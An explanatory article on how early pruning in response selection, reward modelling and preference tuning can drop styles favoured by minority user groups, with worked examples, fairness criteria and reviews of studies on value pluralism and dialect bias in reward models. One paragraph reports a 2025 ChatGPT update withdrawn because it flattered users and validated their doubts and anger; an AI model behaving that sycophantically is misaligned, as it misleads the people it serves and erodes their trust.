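# Early pruning in adaptive selection and the loss of minority response styles

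## How systems choose among response styles, and who can lose

A language model can answer the same question in many ways, and the company that runs it has to choose which ones users will see. Many systems use adaptive selection, in which they generate several candidate responses, score them, and spend further effort only on those that score well. Pruning removes the weaker candidates, and early pruning removes them permanently before much feedback has arrived. This saves money, since each remaining candidate uses computation and human ratings, and it usually does little harm, since most of the removed candidates are poor. But it can also remove a response style that a small group of users values and most others dislike. Such a style tends to score badly when most ratings come from users outside that group, and once it is permanently removed, users can no longer rate it.

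### Styles and the groups that prefer them

A response style is the manner of an answer (its tone, directness, length, dialect, or the values it puts forward), as distinct from its correctness. Two replies to a question about a sprained ankle can give the same sound advice, one in a blunt sentence and the other in four gentle paragraphs. A user group is a set of people who share a taste in style, whatever their age or country, such as everyone who wants the blunt sentence. A minority style is one that a small group prefers and most other users do not.

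People differ a fair amount in these tastes. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where people read two anonymous models' answers to their own prompt and pick the better one. A language model graded every answer for accuracy, so they could estimate tastes in formatting, length and tone with accuracy held fixed. Accuracy mattered most to voters, but style mattered too, and they disagreed about it. For someone of average tastes, an answer with a table beats an otherwise identical answer without one 54% of the time, yet 42% of users prefer the answer without it. About 46% dislike emoji, and only 9% prefer shorter answers, which makes brevity a minority style on that site.

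These figures come from a statistical model that treats each vote as independent. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the spread may reflect the same person's tastes changing between votes. The 9% may therefore be partly a fixed group and partly ordinary users who were in a hurry.

### From candidates to a deployed model

A typical pipeline generates candidates, scores them, makes a first cut, collects ratings from users, cuts again, and then either deploys the survivors or trains a model on them. This description is a composite, and published accounts usually cover only part of the process.

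*RubricHub* (2026) describes one way systems choose among responses, using grading checklists to make training data. Several models answer the same query. A scoring function adds up the checklist items each answer satisfies and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The pipeline drops every answer that scores below a threshold and keeps the top scorer as a training example.

In other systems the score comes from a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons to give any response a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example of such a comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. A person asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The person preferred the second reply. A reward model learns from many such pairs which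 responses should score higher. Style can affect the score this way without anyone identifying it as a factor. The preferred reply was more accurate, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the vote alone does not show how much each of these counted.

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a system generates n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models in nearly this setting, with four responses per prompt. For most prompts, exactly one of the four is acceptable, and the benchmark counts how often the reward model ranks it first, but questions of style have no predetermined correct response.

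To learn from user ratings, designers often use a bandit algorithm, a procedure that chooses which option to try next based on the feedback received so far. Each option is called an arm, a name taken from slot machines. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news website that shows each reader one headline and observes whether the reader clicks. Each headline is an arm. The site gets no feedback on the headlines it did not show, so it must keep trying different ones to find the best. Designers commonly judge these algorithms by regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. In a language-model system, an arm may be a single response, a prompt, or a whole style.

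Elimination permanently removes an arm from further trials. In the version in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the algorithm tries every arm equally often, drops those that are clearly doing poorly, gives the rest four times as many trials, and repeats. *A Multi-Agent Conversational Bandit Approach to Online Evaluation and Selection* (Dai, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies elimination to language-model responses. Each response is an arm, and users may prefer a humorous or a formal tone. After each phase, the system drops responses whose estimated appeal is too far below the highest estimate. The algorithm estimates one set of tastes from all the devices that send it feedback. This personalizes the selection if one person owns the devices, but the estimate would blend everyone's tastes if the devices belonged to a mixed population.

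What survives may then go into preference tuning, which trains a language model towards preferred responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the model for responses that a reward model scores highly, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this stage as largely a matter of style. In *PRISM-X*'s (2026) experiments, for instance, models wrote substantially longer answers after preference tuning.

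Deployment can add another round of selection, this time between whole models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a candidate model for ChatGPT goes through automated evaluations, checks by expert testers, and a trial with a small number of users, which the company judges by aggregate measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In April 2025, an update did well in that trial even though some testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Although this failure was not the loss of a minority style, aggregate measures would be a poor safeguard against such a loss, because they can rise while approval within a small group falls.

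### Why developers prune

The case for pruning is strong because full evaluation is slow and expensive. Dai and colleagues cite an evaluation of 205 prompts on 784 school mathematics questions that took 78 hours of GPU time, even with a small model and questions that a computer can mark. Judging style requires people, or at least a model trained on people's judgements, and human feedback is expensive. Some systems also save computation by stopping an unpromising response before it is finished, which *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists among the ways to make best-of-n more efficient.

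Most discarded examples are also discarded for good reason. *CacheRL* (2026), which trained agents to call software tools, reports that only 44% of 1,527 candidate examples scored at least three out of five for answer quality. Adding the better ones to the training data raised the model's validation reward from 0.432 to 0.607. But the examples that passed averaged 1.5 tool calls each, against 8.1 in the original data, partly because an earlier filter had already excluded long ones. Training on them alone cut the rate at which the model called tools from 83% to 52%, and mixing the original data back in restored it. Tool calling is not a chat style, but the same mechanism applies, because a filter for quality can also select for whatever traits happen to accompany quality in the surviving examples.

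### An example with three styles

Suppose 85% of a service's users belong to a majority and 15% to a minority, and the service can answer in style P, Q or M. The table gives the chance that a user approves of an answer in each style. All the numbers are invented.

| Style | Majority (85% of users) | Minority (15% of users) | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.655 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.5775 |
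| M | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.475 |

Each average weights the two groups by their size:

- P: 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.655
- Q: 0.85 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.45 = 0.5775
- M: 0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.475

M ranks last, although minority users approve of 90% of its answers, the highest rate for any style in either group. If a service gives everyone P, minority users approve of 40% of the answers they get.

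Style M can disappear from this service in three ways. All three look the same from the outside, because the service never answers in style M, but each needs a different repair.

Loss by absence means that the style was never among the candidates. The model that wrote the candidates may rarely produce M unprompted, or the engineer who wrote the prompts may not have thought of it. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, observe that methods for choosing among prompts often assume a pre-generated pool, which limits the search for anything new. Even a million ratings of P and Q would provide no information about M, so someone has to add M to the pool.

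Loss by criterion means that the chosen definition of "best" ranks the style low, however much data the service collects. If the service keeps the style with the highest average approval, it should drop M, and with perfect information it would do so at once. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example with a less lopsided split, in which 60% of raters like direct answers, 40% like careful caveats, and training on the averaged preference pushes the model towards directness. In the P, Q and M example, M would have the highest average only if the minority exceeded 37.5% of all users. More ratings would only confirm that M's average is lower, so the remedy has to be a different criterion.

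Loss by thin evidence happens when the service drops a style before the group that values it has given enough ratings. Suppose the service switches to a rule that keeps any style that is some group's favourite. M now qualifies, but the service may not detect this if it makes the first cut after only ten randomly chosen users have rated each style. The chance that none of M's ten raters belongs to the minority is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%. In that case all of M's ratings come from the majority, and it looks like a 0.40 style. Even if one rater is from the minority, there is a one-in-ten chance that this user rates M unfavourably. More data solves this problem, because as minority ratings accumulate, their average settles near 0.90 and the rule keeps M, provided that the service can tell which ratings come from the minority and that M is still available to be rated.

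These losses can also hide one another. If a team notices that M is missing from the pool and adds it, the average-approval rule may remove it a week later, and the team may wrongly conclude that users had no interest in it.

### What makes a cut early

A cut is early when it is irreversible and comes before the system has enough ratings from the relevant group to judge the style. The number of ratings from that group matters, not the total. A cut after 10,000 ratings is early if hardly any came from the minority, while a cut after 300 may be well timed if 100 of them did. A low score is not harmful by itself if the system still tries the style occasionally and can promote it again.

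The history of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shows the value of being able to reverse a cut. OpenAI (2026) recounts that it withdrew the model from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, then restored it after some paying subscribers said they needed more time to move their work over and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". The company still had the model, and it learned that it should restore it from people who had used it. Users could not ask for the return of a style that a filter removed before launch, because they would never have seen it. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o again the following month, on the grounds that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models offered settings for warmth and tone. By then OpenAI had plenty of usage data, so anyone who thinks the second retirement was a mistake is disputing the criterion or whether the new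 settings are a fair substitute, and more ratings would not resolve either dispute.

No one knows how often early pruning deprives a minority of its preferred style in practice. No published experiment appears to have followed one style in a deployed language model from the candidate pool through scoring, user ratings and elimination to the training of the next model. Bandit theory includes proofs about elimination under stated assumptions, and separate studies measure single stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), for example, tracks how much variety a model's answers lose at each stage of training. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of cultural-value questions and found that the models became harder to steer to the other side. They caution that their setup does not represent deployed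 models, whose training combines many objectives. Nobody has measured whether losses at successive stages add up, or whether a later stage sometimes restores what an earlier one removed.

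## Deciding what "best" means when user groups disagree

When the selection criterion eliminates a style, the remedy is a different criterion, so a team needs to know which styles each alternative would keep. In the example, four reasonable criteria each keep a different set of styles.

Let a(g, s) be the chance that a user in group g approves of style s, and let w(g) be the group's share of all users.

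- Highest average: keep the style with the largest sum, over all groups, of w(g) × a(g, s).
- Best worst-group value, or max-min: find each style's lowest a(g, s) in any group, and keep the style whose lowest value is highest.
- Pareto set: drop a style only if some other style has at least as high an a(g, s) in every group and a higher one in at least one group.
- Best style for each group: for every group g, keep the style with the largest a(g, s).

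| Criterion | Styles kept | Majority approval | Minority approval | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | P | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.655 |
| Best worst-group value | Q | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.5775 |
| Pareto set | P, Q, M | depends on who gets which style | depends on who gets which style | depends on who gets which style |
| Best style for each group | P and M | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

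Q wins under max-min because its lowest approval rate is 0.45, while P and M each fall to 0.40 in one group. All three styles are in the Pareto set because P is the majority's favourite, M is the minority's, and Q does better than P among minority users and better than M among majority users.

### One style for everyone

When everyone must get the same answer, as with a public notice, a simple reason to use the average is that it counts each user once. Moving from P to M would raise each minority user's approval by 0.50 and lower each majority user's by 0.30, but there are nearly six majority users for every minority user.

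Max-min leaves out w(g), so a large group cannot outvote a small one. This appeals to people who worry about the same minority losing every vote. In the example, however, it achieves rather little. Moving from P to Q raises minority approval by 5 percentage points but lowers majority approval by 10, and the service ends up with a style that neither group likes best.

The result changes if the service may mix styles. If it randomly uses P for 62.5% of answers and M for 37.5%, each group approves of 58.75% of answers, well above the 45% minimum under Q. A team that applies max-min to mixtures would therefore drop Q and keep P and M, while a team that applies it to single styles would keep Q and drop the other two. A drawback of the mixture, which these approval rates don't measure, is that the assistant's manner changes unpredictably for every user.

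*Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proposes a different way to protect the worst-off group, which is to minimize the largest regret. A group's regret is how much less it values the chosen response than its favourite. In the paper's example, one user values three responses at 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and another values them at 0, 10 and 1. Max-min picks the third response because its lowest value is 0.02, compared with 0.01 for the second response. But choosing the third over the second gains the first user only 0.01 and loses the other user 9, so the regret rule picks the second.

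In the invented service, the regret rule selects M. Giving everyone M leaves the majority 0.30 short of its favourite, whereas P leaves the minority 0.50 short and Q leaves it 0.45 short. The regret rule therefore selects the style that 85% of users like least, while another rule for protecting the worst-off group selects Q. A team that wants to be fair to minorities still has to decide which rule to use.

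Keeping the whole Pareto set avoids this choice. It drops only styles that would lose under every positive weighting of the groups, so it suits an early cut, when a later stage can still decide which users get which style. Bandit algorithms can find the set from noisy ratings. But keeping the whole set may prune very little, because with many groups, most styles will suit some group slightly better than the alternatives do.

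### Giving each group its own style

Serving each group its favourite yields 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.73, against 0.655 for giving everyone P. The whole gain goes to minority users, and majority users lose nothing. There would be little reason to consider anything else if the service did not have to know which style to give each user.

The system could guess each user's group from past behaviour. Suppose it is right with probability c, and a wrong guess gives the user the other group's favourite. Each group approves of the other's favourite 40% of the time, so overall approval is 0.73c + 0.40(1 − c). This exceeds 0.655 only if c is above about 77%. At that accuracy, minority users approve of 79% of answers and majority users approve of 63%, down from 70% because wrong guesses give some of them the minority's favourite.

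Asking users which style they want is safer, because if P is the default and only people who prefer M switch to it, average approval cannot fall. But a setting helps only those who find it. If a fifth of minority users found it and switched, the average would rise from 0.655 to 0.67.

A service can also show several answers and let the user pick. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) analyses a model that writes k responses to each prompt, and proves that the best win rate any method can guarantee in general against a rival offering one response is k/(k + 1). Meeting that guarantee requires including any response that is the favourite of more than 1/(k + 1) of users. A group of 15% exceeds this threshold only when k is at least 6. In the example, two answers would be enough, one in P and one in M, but a designer who does not know the groups beforehand cannot rely on two being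 enough.

Six answers are a lot to read. Cai and Zheng suggest that a small auxiliary model could predict the user's choice, but the service would then be guessing again which answer the user wants. A service also can't simply sample six answers from an ordinary preference-tuned model, because such a model may produce the majority's preferred response nearly every time.

### When the average is good enough

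Some disagreement between raters comes from inconsistent judgments rather than different tastes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people repeated a set of comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Even when they had first called one response much better, they favoured it again only 74% of the time.

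If each person had a settled preference in every pair and voted for it 80% of the time, the expected rate would be 68%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical tastes would then disagree on about a third of pairs. This is only a rough guide because the sample is ten people, but a team that took every disagreement as evidence of a minority style would find minorities even among people with identical tastes. Averaging is the right way to handle this kind of noise.

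Groups can also be hard to define. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles and only about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks. These figures describe attitudes, not response styles, but they suggest that sorting users by a convenient label may leave most of the variation inside the groups, where each group's average approval rate can still hide a minority. When language models simulated the same respondents, political views explained 60–69% of the variation in gender-role attitudes. This is a reason for caution about experiments that use language models to simulate users, which are common in this field.

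*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to tell whether a pooled model is good enough. It measures the room for personalization as the gap between how well a pooled model predicts a person's choices and how consistent that person is. Only one of its three data sets had human raters, five people who compared summaries of Reddit posts. The majority's choice matched each rater's own 81–87% of the time, which leaves little to gain from personalization. In a synthetic data set, the match was as low as 33% for some simulated users. Summaries probably leave less room for differences in style than conversation does, so people may disagree more about chat responses than these raters did about summaries.

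A team that wants the highest average may not get it from pairwise comparisons, however, because a comparison shows which response a user preferred but shows little about how strongly. Suppose the minority in the example grew to 40% of users. M would then have the higher average, 0.60 against 0.58. But if users comparing P and M nearly always picked the one that suits them, P would win close to 60% of the comparisons.

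*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this problem as distortion, the worst-case ratio between the highest achievable average utility and the average utility that a training method delivers. The bounds depend on β, which measures how sharply users' choices follow their utilities. When each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly β/2 for large β, and RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least roughly β. A team can therefore lose a style that is best on average, because choosing from such comparisons can be closer to majority rule than to maximizing average utility.

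### What a single reward model can represent

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known formal result on this problem. It proves that a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons must misrepresent a group with distinctive tastes. The proof assumes a finite number of groups, unlimited feedback, and rewards that are linear in a fixed set of bounded features. It also assumes that comparisons within each group follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards.

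The argument has two steps. With unlimited data, training on pooled comparisons recovers the population's average preference, Σ η(u) × p(u), where η(u) is group u's share of the feedback and p(u) is its distribution of preferences. An average of different distributions cannot equal each of them. The parameters of the pooled reward, φ*, must therefore differ from those of the group's own reward, φ*(u), by a minimum amount:

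‖φ* − φ*(u)‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D

D is the bound on the features. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their preferences, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any outcome. The factor 1 − η(u) is 0.85 for the 15% minority in the example and 0.15 for the majority.

In the second step, a language model that maximizes the pooled reward scores lower on the group's own reward than a model built for that group would. The theorem gives a lower bound on this shortfall, and the bound rises as the group's tastes become more distinctive and as its share of the feedback shrinks.

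The result is narrower than the paper's word "impossibility" suggests. It applies to a reward model that has no information about who is asking, so it doesn't cover a model that receives the user's group or stated preference. The minimum shortfall may also be small. The theorem gives no particular support to max-min, because any single policy must disappoint someone when groups have different favourites. In the example, no one style can give the majority 0.70 and the minority 0.90, whatever criterion the service adopts.

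In the same paper's experiments, GPT-4 played two groups of users with opposed preferences, and the researchers varied the groups' relative sizes. With equal numbers, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. At a ratio of two to one, its accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49%, and at ten to one it fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

Their remedy clusters users by their choices, fits a reward model to each cluster, and then repeatedly trains the language model to improve the reward of whichever group is worst off. In one test, the resulting max-min model beat the original in 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A single-reward model trained on data from the two groups in a ten-to-one ratio scored 55% and 45%. However, the max-min model seems to have been trained on groups of equal size, so it is fairer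 to compare it with the single-reward model trained on equal groups, which scored 56% and 52%. The max-min model beat those scores by under 2 points for the first group and 8 points for the second.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller simulation of response styles, with three groups of 20 artificial raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A pooled reward model predicted 56% of one group's choices and about 40% of each of the others', while separate models for clusters of raters reached 64–73%. The paper calls the best-served group the majority, but all three groups were the same size, so unequal numbers cannot explain the gap. The pooled model was right only 47% of the time overall, which makes it a weak baseline.

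### Max-min when the minority is small

The max-min criterion ignores group size, but group size still affects how accurately each group's preferences can be estimated. The method needs a separate reward model for each group, and the minority's model is trained only on the minority's comparisons. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, point out that the error bound on such a model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. If a group supplies 1% of the data, its bound is about ten times as wide as one based on all the data.

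They propose learning a common set of features from everyone's comparisons, so that each group's own data only have to determine how much that group cares about each feature. They compared this shared method with max-min on two tasks, using simulated groups whose true preferences they knew:

- Film reviews, with GPT-2. The majority wanted concise text. The minority's score gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to concision.
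- School mathematics, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The majority's score gave 80% to brevity and 20% to correctness. The minority's gave 80% to step-by-step Socratic explanation and 20% to correctness.

The table shows the average minority score, with higher values better.

| Minority share of the data | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, max-min | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
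| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A max-min model with access to the true preferences scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. On reviews, max-min served the minority steadily worse as its share shrank. On mathematics, max-min did worst at a 5% minority share, recovered somewhat at 1%, and beat the shared method at 15% and 20%. Both tasks also included a trait that the two groups had in common, and the shared method exploits such overlap.

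I would not read much into the exact crossover point, but the general problem seems real.

 A team can adopt max-min to prevent loss by criterion and still lose the minority's style to thin evidence.

### Personalized or aggregated preferences

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues against seeking a single target, mainly because the average user may not exist. If tastes form separate clusters, the average can fall between them, where there are no users. A pooled reward also cannot distinguish a question on which everyone is lukewarm from one on which people are evenly split. The harm adds up for someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and directness, who gets a poor fit on all three.

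The paper claims that personalization helps these users without making anyone else worse off. In the example, that is true only if the service never mistakes a majority user for a minority one.

The paper also answers several objections. One is that most people are content with current models, to which the paper replies that they have never seen a better-fitting alternative. Another is cost, and here the paper points to small per-user add-ons, thousands of which can run on one graphics processor. The most serious objection is that society needs shared standards for how these systems behave. The paper proposes bounded personalization, in which tone, length and format adapt to the user while factual accuracy and safety rules stay the same for everyone. Value-laden topics fall in between and need safeguards. This would open most aspects of response style to personalization, with limits on value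 framing.

The reply about contented users can be tested, and one test went against it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared two answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal memories and one without. They preferred the personalized answer 38.7% of the time and the other 41.9%, and otherwise saw no difference. When the instructions pushed the model to personalize wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The study shows that giving a model access to personal memories can make people like its answers less. It does not show that people would reject a tone they had chosen, because it varied the use of personal information more than style.

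A large part of the difficulty is predicting which response suits a particular user. No model tested in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) exceeded 76% accuracy at this task. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models whose scores correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalized answers, although trained human raters also agreed only moderately with one another.

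Personalizing reward models can also reduce their performance on safety and reasoning benchmarks, by up to 20% in tests by Dong and colleagues. The system also starts with no data about new users. The same researchers tested adaptation with 30, 100 and 300 comparisons per person, and even 30 is a lot to ask of someone who has just signed up. A detailed profile also creates risks of manipulation and loss of privacy, because communication preferences can reveal a person's politics or health.

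Many of these drawbacks come from trying to model each person in detail. The service in the example needs only two styles and one setting. That simple setup may provide most of the benefit when users can recognize the minority style and ask for it.

### What the raters are there to do

The choice of criterion also depends on why a company asks people for ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, the people who compare responses. The reason to include minority users among them, if there is one, depends on the role.

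Under extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. OpenAI's InstructGPT project in 2022 worked largely this way, and it tended to reject candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. A representative pool of annotators has no purpose under this approach, and a minority rating that departs from the designers' view counts as a mistake.

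When annotators serve as a source of evidence, they tell the designers something the designers do not know. If the question is what users like, the annotator pool should mirror the users, and the designers should record the spread of opinion instead of a majority verdict. That fits well with keeping both P and M. If the question is factual, such as whether an answer could cause harm, having a varied pool matters more than matching the proportions of users, because people in particular situations notice harms that others miss.

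When annotators have the authority to decide what "best" means, that authority comes from the people they represent, as in a small legislature. Their legitimacy depends on being selected randomly or representatively. Majority rule is a natural starting point, but there may be reasons to give a small group more influence than its size alone would give it.

For style, Coyne mostly favours extension, because a company has a property interest and a reputation at stake in how its model talks, and users have no moral claim to a say in whether the tone is excited or neutral. On this view, dropping M may be bad business without wronging anyone. This is persuasive for a jokey register, but less so for a dialect or a way of framing values. Coyne also treats the cultural appropriateness of a tone as a matter of community standards, about which annotators provide evidence that designers lack.

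A company's procedures have to match the role it chooses for its raters. If it recruits a representative pool and then removes people for disagreeing with its staff, it loses the information it recruited them to provide, and raters with minority tastes are likely to be among the first removed.

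## Assembling candidate responses and scoring them with a reward model

A criterion can keep style M only if the pool contains an answer in that style. The usual way to build a pool is to send the same prompt to a model several times. The answers differ because the model chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. But the answers may differ only in wording, so even a large pool can contain a single style.

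### What people prefer and what models write

The most direct evidence comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which compared the answers people prefer with the answers models write to the same prompts. The researchers compiled 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help. For each prompt, they generated answers with a model and selected three by hand, two at opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced between them.

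About 70% of the prompts concerned two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion and custom, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and social change. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. When someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, for instance, a traditional answer might be that their faith can comfort them, and a secular one that healing takes time. Either could be a good answer, and they differ in value framing, which is part of response style.

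The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts in a local language. For each prompt, they chose a favourite from the three selected answers and the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B model. The researchers gave a choice 1 point if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented, and 0.5 if it was balanced. They averaged each person's points on each dimension. In all five countries, scores clustered around the balanced middle, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four quadrants.

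The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. A GPT-4o judge compared each model's answer with the balanced one and placed it on the same scale. In English, all 21 models fell almost entirely in the secular-rational, self-expressive quadrant. Only 41% of people fell within the models' range, meaning that they scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some shifted towards traditional and survival values.

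Many of the other 59% mostly chose balanced answers rather than traditional ones. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the ordinary Llama answer, which may understate how content people are with the default. Each person's score rests on few choices, because only about 14 of their 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, or seven each if they were evenly split. Someone who picked among the three selected answers at random would often score 0.35 or 0.65 on a dimension. Luck affects the models' scores less because they average over all the prompts, so the comparison exaggerates how varied people are relative to models. This difference cannot explain why 21 models all score on the same side of the centre.

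For someone building a pool, a more useful measure is how often a set of candidates includes a given kind of answer. Zhang and colleagues looked at sets of four, usually the most that people compare at once. With ordinary sampling, only 15% of sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival-oriented one, averaged across models. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because more randomness in word choice need not produce more variety in values.

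Generating more answers could remedy this, but it takes a lot of compute. If a model has the same chance of writing a traditional answer every time, and 15% of sets of four contain one, then that chance is about 4% per answer. A pool would need about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of including one, and more if the chance varies between prompts.

### Asking for answers that differ

Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with sets of four by asking one model to write all four answers in a single reply, with a prompt that begins "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The model then has its earlier answers in context as it writes each new one. In ordinary sampling, it writes each answer without access to the others, so it may write the same kind of answer four times. Zhang and colleagues call their method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes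 another of the same kind less likely.

The prompt doesn't name any values, yet the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one from 30% to 53%. The models could evidently already write such answers but rarely did by default. Even with the prompt, 40% of sets had no traditional answer and 47% had no survival-oriented one.

The researchers also tested whether a more varied pool helps a model learn what different people want. They took prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries discussed values and other topics with language models. They then built three sets of training data, which differed only in where the candidates came from:

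- Llama-3.3-70B, with ordinary sampling.
- 21 different models, with ordinary sampling (these were PRISM's original answers).
- Llama-3.3-70B, with negatively correlated sampling.

For each of the four values, a GPT-4o judge played a user who holds that value and picked the candidate that expressed it better. The researchers used these choices to adapt two Llama models in four ways. One method put ten examples in the prompt. The other three trained the model, using supervised fine-tuning (training it to imitate the preferred answers), DPO, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The judge then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's.

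With ordinary candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on the target value only about half the time, as expected if training had changed nothing. With negatively correlated candidates, they won about 70–90% of the time. One model that had to produce four different answers therefore made a better candidate pool than 21 models sampled independently. Training also improved for secular-rational and self-expression values, which models already express. This makes sense, because a model can learn a value from a comparison only if the two answers differ on it.

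The judge is a weak point. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, it was right 85.8% of the time on the traditional–secular dimension and 78.3% on the survival–self-expression dimension. The comparison between pools is fair because the same judge labelled all three data sets and graded all the resulting models. But a model could have learned to write answers that the judge labels as traditional, and religious users might not prefer those answers.

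The two dimensions are also broad. Zhang and colleagues chose them to show that ordinary sampling fails even on some of the best-documented differences between people. They acknowledge that human values vary in other ways, and their results do not cover bluntness, humour or length. If M in the example is a blunt style, a request for diverse values might produce four answers with different principles and the same gentle tone. A team that already knows about M can ask for it directly. A general request for variety is more useful for finding styles that nobody on the team has thought of, although it can produce only those that the model associates with the request.

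Using this method, the researchers collected and released Community Alignment, a data set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated answers and one ordinary Llama answer. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set, so other researchers can see how opinions differ on the same answers. The training experiment used the judge's choices rather than these annotators', so it doesn't show how much a model would gain from learning what people actually chose.

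### How much style affects the score

Once M is in the pool, its survival depends on its score, which can vary with the style of the answer. Dialect is a good test of this because the same content can be written in two dialects. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, and on what they call White Mainstream English, also known as standard American English. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark that provides a better and a worse answer to each prompt, and used software with grammar and spelling rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American Language. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

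All 17 models became less accurate at picking the better answer, by 4 percentage points on average (range 1 to 7), and the decline was statistically significant for 12 of them. Both answers in each comparison were in the same dialect, so a pipeline that used such a model would keep some poor answers in African American Language and drop some good ones, but it would not necessarily drop the dialect.

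To find out whether the dialect itself lowers the score, Mire and colleagues compared the scores of each answer's African American Language and mainstream English versions. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, with standardized effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03, conventionally considered moderate to large. They did so even when the prompt was in African American Language. A service that returned the highest-scoring answer would therefore tend to reply in mainstream English to people who had written in their own dialect.

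The result was much weaker with human-written text. This test used 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets in African American Language with mainstream versions written by people. Six models scored the mainstream text higher, nine scored the African American Language text higher, and two showed no significant difference.

One possible reason is that the software's translations read awkwardly. Speakers of the dialect rated the output of the spelling rules 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, and a reward model may penalize awkward text in any dialect. The tweets are a poor test too, because they came without prompts and look little like the answers that reward models usually score. The drop in accuracy on machine-translated text is well supported, but the claim that reward models penalize the dialect as people write it needs a better test, with natural answers to real prompts.

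A low score for African American Language might also sometimes match what its speakers want from a chatbot. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A team has to ask users which reply style they prefer, because it cannot infer this from the way they write.

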